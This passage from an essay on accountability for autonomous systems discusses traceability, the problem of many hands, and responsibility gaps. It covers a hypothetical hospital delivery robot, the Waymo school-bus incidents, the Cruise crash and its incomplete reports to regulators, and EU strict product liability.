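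Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that records should serve this kind of inquiry. He says traceability has to cover what a system did, how people built it and for what purpose, and connect all of this to the goals of governance. A trace of "door open" should therefore continue past the sensor reading to the rule on how old a reading may be, the person who set that rule or failed to, and the duty behind it, such as getting urgent medicine to the ward on time.

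Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, argues that even a complete trace may not show whether a decision was justified, and proposes checks that can block a software release. Among other things, the approval must cover the deployed version, come from someone entitled to give it, and come after the evidence it relies on. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems. None recorded by default a fingerprint of the complete configuration that determines an AI system's behaviour, including its model version, instructions and tools. Without one, it is hard to prove that the approved system is the one that ran. The proposed checks are formal, though, and can't show whether the approver had read the evidence.

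### When several parties contributed

It can be difficult to pick out one contributor, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. For example, the people who write a rule may leave before anyone discovers that it works badly, and their successors may follow it without knowing why. A forum can respond by holding accountable the whole organisation, its head, any of its members, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option the fairest to individuals, but it takes the most evidence.

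Many hands needn't be a problem inside one company, because a forum can hold the company accountable and let it sort out its staff's contributions. This works less well in the delivery example, where the contributors belong to four organisations with separate contracts and each can blame the others.

A stricter definition of accountability from computer science identifies nobody in the failed delivery. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) defines a protocol as accountable if it can identify every party whose deviation from the protocol caused a security violation. But the delivery failed without anyone breaking a written rule. The sensor met its specification, the planner used a valid model, and the executive followed its default.

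For learned controllers, Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that there may be nobody to hold responsible, even in principle. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. The makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to predict its behaviour, so blaming them would be unfair. The best reply is that they could still predict that it would sometimes behave unpredictably. A hospital that lets a robot with a learned controller carry urgent medicine without a backup has made an ordinary, avoidable decision. This reply is convincing where the type of failure was foreseeable, as with a shut door, but weaker where careful testing gave no hint of it.

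Elish (2019) describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and its makers. The main objection is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. The operator in the Tempe crash, for instance, was distracted by her phone when her job was to watch the road. But Uber had also chosen to have only one person watch a car that rarely required intervention. An auditor should therefore find out what the operator could see, how much time she had, and who designed the job.

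### Was it reasonable to leave out a closing door?

The model in version 12 contains the fact "door open" and a detour for when it is false, so its modeller knew that the door could be shut. The model leaves out the chance that the door closes after the sensor's last reading. Many engineers leave out such events to keep the model simple, and rely on replanning instead. The omission was reasonable if, when the installer released the model, there was good evidence that the door rarely closed before the robot arrived and that the robot could recover if it did.

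The auditor has to judge the estimate by what the installer could have known at the time, since one shut door doesn't prove that the estimate was bad. Under the earlier expected-cost calculation, going through the door was better if it was shut less than 30 per cent of the time, but that calculation left out harm to a patient. A 5 per cent chance of delay may be acceptable for vitamins but not for an emergency antibiotic.

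The robot couldn't recover because the executive replanned when a command failed but not when one timed out. The modeller could defend the simple model, and the manufacturer could defend a default that installers were free to change. The installer had both the model and the replanning rule, so it was in the best position to notice that they didn't work together. Testing the robot once with an old "open" reading and a shut door would have revealed the problem. The installer therefore has the most to explain of the four parties.

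The auditor then needs the approvals. Suppose the installer's files contain these entries.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Modeller notes that the door may close during a trip and relies on replanning |
| 10 March | Hospital's pharmacy manager approves version 11 |
| 2 April | Installer releases version 12 with the same assumption and no new approval |

The hospital never approved version 12, and the files contain no test of the replanning that the modeller relied on. If the manager had seen the robot fail such a test and approved version 12 anyway, the hospital would share the fault. The hospital would also have more to explain if it had promised to keep the door open during the day and later started closing it to control infection.

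### Austin, January 2026: a wrong answer to the car's question

A clear log of a human mistake can tempt people to stop looking for other causes. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus. The robotaxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and no crash occurred.

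| Subject | What the exchange settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The answer was wrong | What the assistant could see, for how long, and with what training |
| The car's question | The car had already stopped when it asked | Why it asked |
| The company's design | The car drove on after a single "No" | Whether its own sensors could have overruled the answer |

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question. That is plausible, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events.

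The design matters because even a reliable assistant will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active 900 times, and assistants wrongly say "No" in 9 of them. The signals are inactive 100 times, and assistants correctly say "No" in 99 of them. Of the 108 "No" answers, 9 are wrong, or one in twelve. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might require a second check before a car passes a bus full of children, when waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute.

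Waymo had recently tried to fix a related problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some wrongly concluded that they were in a bus's way and drove past it. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a bus with active signals took priority. The January car drove on almost two months after that update. If the assistant's "No" replaced the car's own belief about the signals, the new priority may never have applied. That would be another fault in the believed state, but the NTSB hasn't confirmed it.

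The school district had also asked Waymo in November to stop operating while its buses were on the road, and the district says Waymo refused. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's view that it performs better around school buses than human drivers do. Waymo's management was responsible for the decision to keep operating, regardless of what the assistant saw.

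The NTSB had explicitly not determined a probable cause, but two days after the preliminary findings, School Bus Fleet blamed the assistant in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). This looks very much like Elish's crumple zone. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from late January, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24, so a final report is unlikely before 2027.

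Later events have made one assistant's mistake a less convincing explanation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further incident on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query isn't a finding of fault, but most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, which suggests that the recalled software was not the only problem.

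### San Francisco, October 2023: a misread collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Without waiting for a human, it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

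| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths show a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, but the car doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
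| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

According to Cruise, Exponent found that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had mistaken the impact for a side collision. A map error contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Like the delivery robot at the shut door, the car carried out a plan that suited its believed state, which was wrong.

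Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. If every part worked as designed, the design itself needs explaining. Cruise's engineers had let the car move again a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for its remote assistants. The assistants connected within 5 seconds, by which time the car was already pulling over. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have continued without checking what had happened. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged such a design, but the published reports don't establish this.

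The Nissan's driver caused the first impact and fled. Cruise emphasised this to the press and regulators, but the first impact didn't explain why Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian. A forum can hold the Nissan's driver accountable for hitting the pedestrian and Cruise for what its car did next.

Cruise then gave an incomplete account. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems interfered in three of them, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left it out. Koopman notes that a paralegal with little oversight filed the reports, but that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft with the same omission. Blaming the paralegal would have created another crumple zone,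 with a junior employee taking the blame for an omission that senior staff had approved.

Cruise also wrote online that it had "proactively" shared the full video with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). According to a declaration filed with the CPUC (2023), this was inaccurate because the company provided the video only after a data request, more than two weeks after the crash.

| Body | Consequence | Reason |
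|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Partly the failure to disclose the dragging |
| CPUC | $112,500 fine | 15 days without a full account, at $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty, extra oversight | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false report to NHTSA |

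Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million (IoT World Today, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*; NHTSA; U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). All of them were for what the company told officials, not for how its car had behaved, so an auditor who studied only the penalties would learn little about why the car misread the collision. Cruise separately paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024), and recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

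The reviews also differ on Cruise's intent. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise's admission deserves more weight than a finding by a law firm it had hired. But California's regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the public still depends largely on the two commissioned reports.

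### Compensation without a faulty step

An injured person may not need to know which step failed, because under strict liability a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The European Union is extending this approach to software through its revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot that entered service in 2025 generally remains under the 1985 directive.

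The claimant must still prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court can consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, so a maker can't avoid liability simply by saying that the controller changed after delivery. The claimant doesn't have to show which component caused the defect, whether planner, sensor or executive.

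Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. In some circumstances, the court presumes what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

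| Circumstance | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

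The company can rebut each presumption. The last one matters most for learned controllers, because a patient can hardly explain how millions of weights led a robot to a shut door. The disclosure rule may also discourage companies from withholding data, as Tesla initially did, by mistake or otherwise, in *Benavides*. But a company can't disclose the planner's believed state if it never logged it, so the rule can't replace a duty to keep records.

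The directive has other limits. It compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and certain losses of property or data. A patient whose medicine was an hour late has no claim if the delay caused no harm. A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would hardly excuse overlooking a door that closes, but it might help the maker of a learned controller that failed in a novel way.

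Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law. The courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

Strict liability largely closes Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation, because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the failure. To repair the product, and often to divide the compensation among themselves, companies still need to know which step caused the failure. A court also needs to know this before it punishes an individual for a particular mistake. Paying compensation doesn't by itself meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because a company can settle without explaining anything.

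### A safer controller or one that is easier to audit

If strict liability can compensate patients without an explanation, a hospital might reasonably prefer an opaque controller that causes less harm. Suppose a hospital group makes 100,000 deliveries a year, and a learned controller would cause 2 harmful delays in that time while a planner would cause 5. Choosing the learned controller would spare three patients a year, and those patients would probably value that more than a good explanation afterwards. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand, because trials show that they work.

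Supporters of the planner can reply that audits would make it safer over time. Suppose each year's audits remove a fifth of the planner's remaining failures, while the learned controller doesn't improve. The planner would cause fewer harmful delays from the sixth year, but wouldn't make up for the extra harm of the first five until the twelfth. Retraining would probably improve the learned controller too, so future audits alone are a weak reason to choose a planner known to be much less safe now.

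A stronger reply is that the difference may not be known. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near her school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that its peer-reviewed model predicted an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the fast braking probably prevented a worse injury. But the comparison assumes a human driver in the same situation, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school when children were arriving. NHTSA is examining how the car should behave there.

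Totals can mislead in a similar way. CBS News counted at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars around Austin's school buses by January 2026. Human drivers had committed more than 10,000 a year before the school district reported a reduction. But humans also drive far more in Austin, so a fair comparison needs the number of times Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus.

Opacity also makes it harder to know whether a safety record will last. A software update can bring back a fault across a whole fleet at once, and a company that doesn't know the cause can't easily test whether its fix worked. Waymo identified a cause for its school-bus problem, yet most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix. People accused of a mistake also have an interest in an auditable system. The assistant in Michigan may need a record of what was on the screen to show whether "No"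 was a careless answer or a reasonable one.

The hospital should choose the controller over the planner if independent tests show that it is clearly safer in the conditions where the hospital will use it, including old sensor readings and shut doors. The hospital should still require a full record of the controller's inputs and outputs, and a separate checker for the most dangerous actions. If the safety advantage is small, or appears only in the manufacturer's own tests, the planner is the better choice, because the hospital can find and correct its faults without relying on the manufacturer's account of them.
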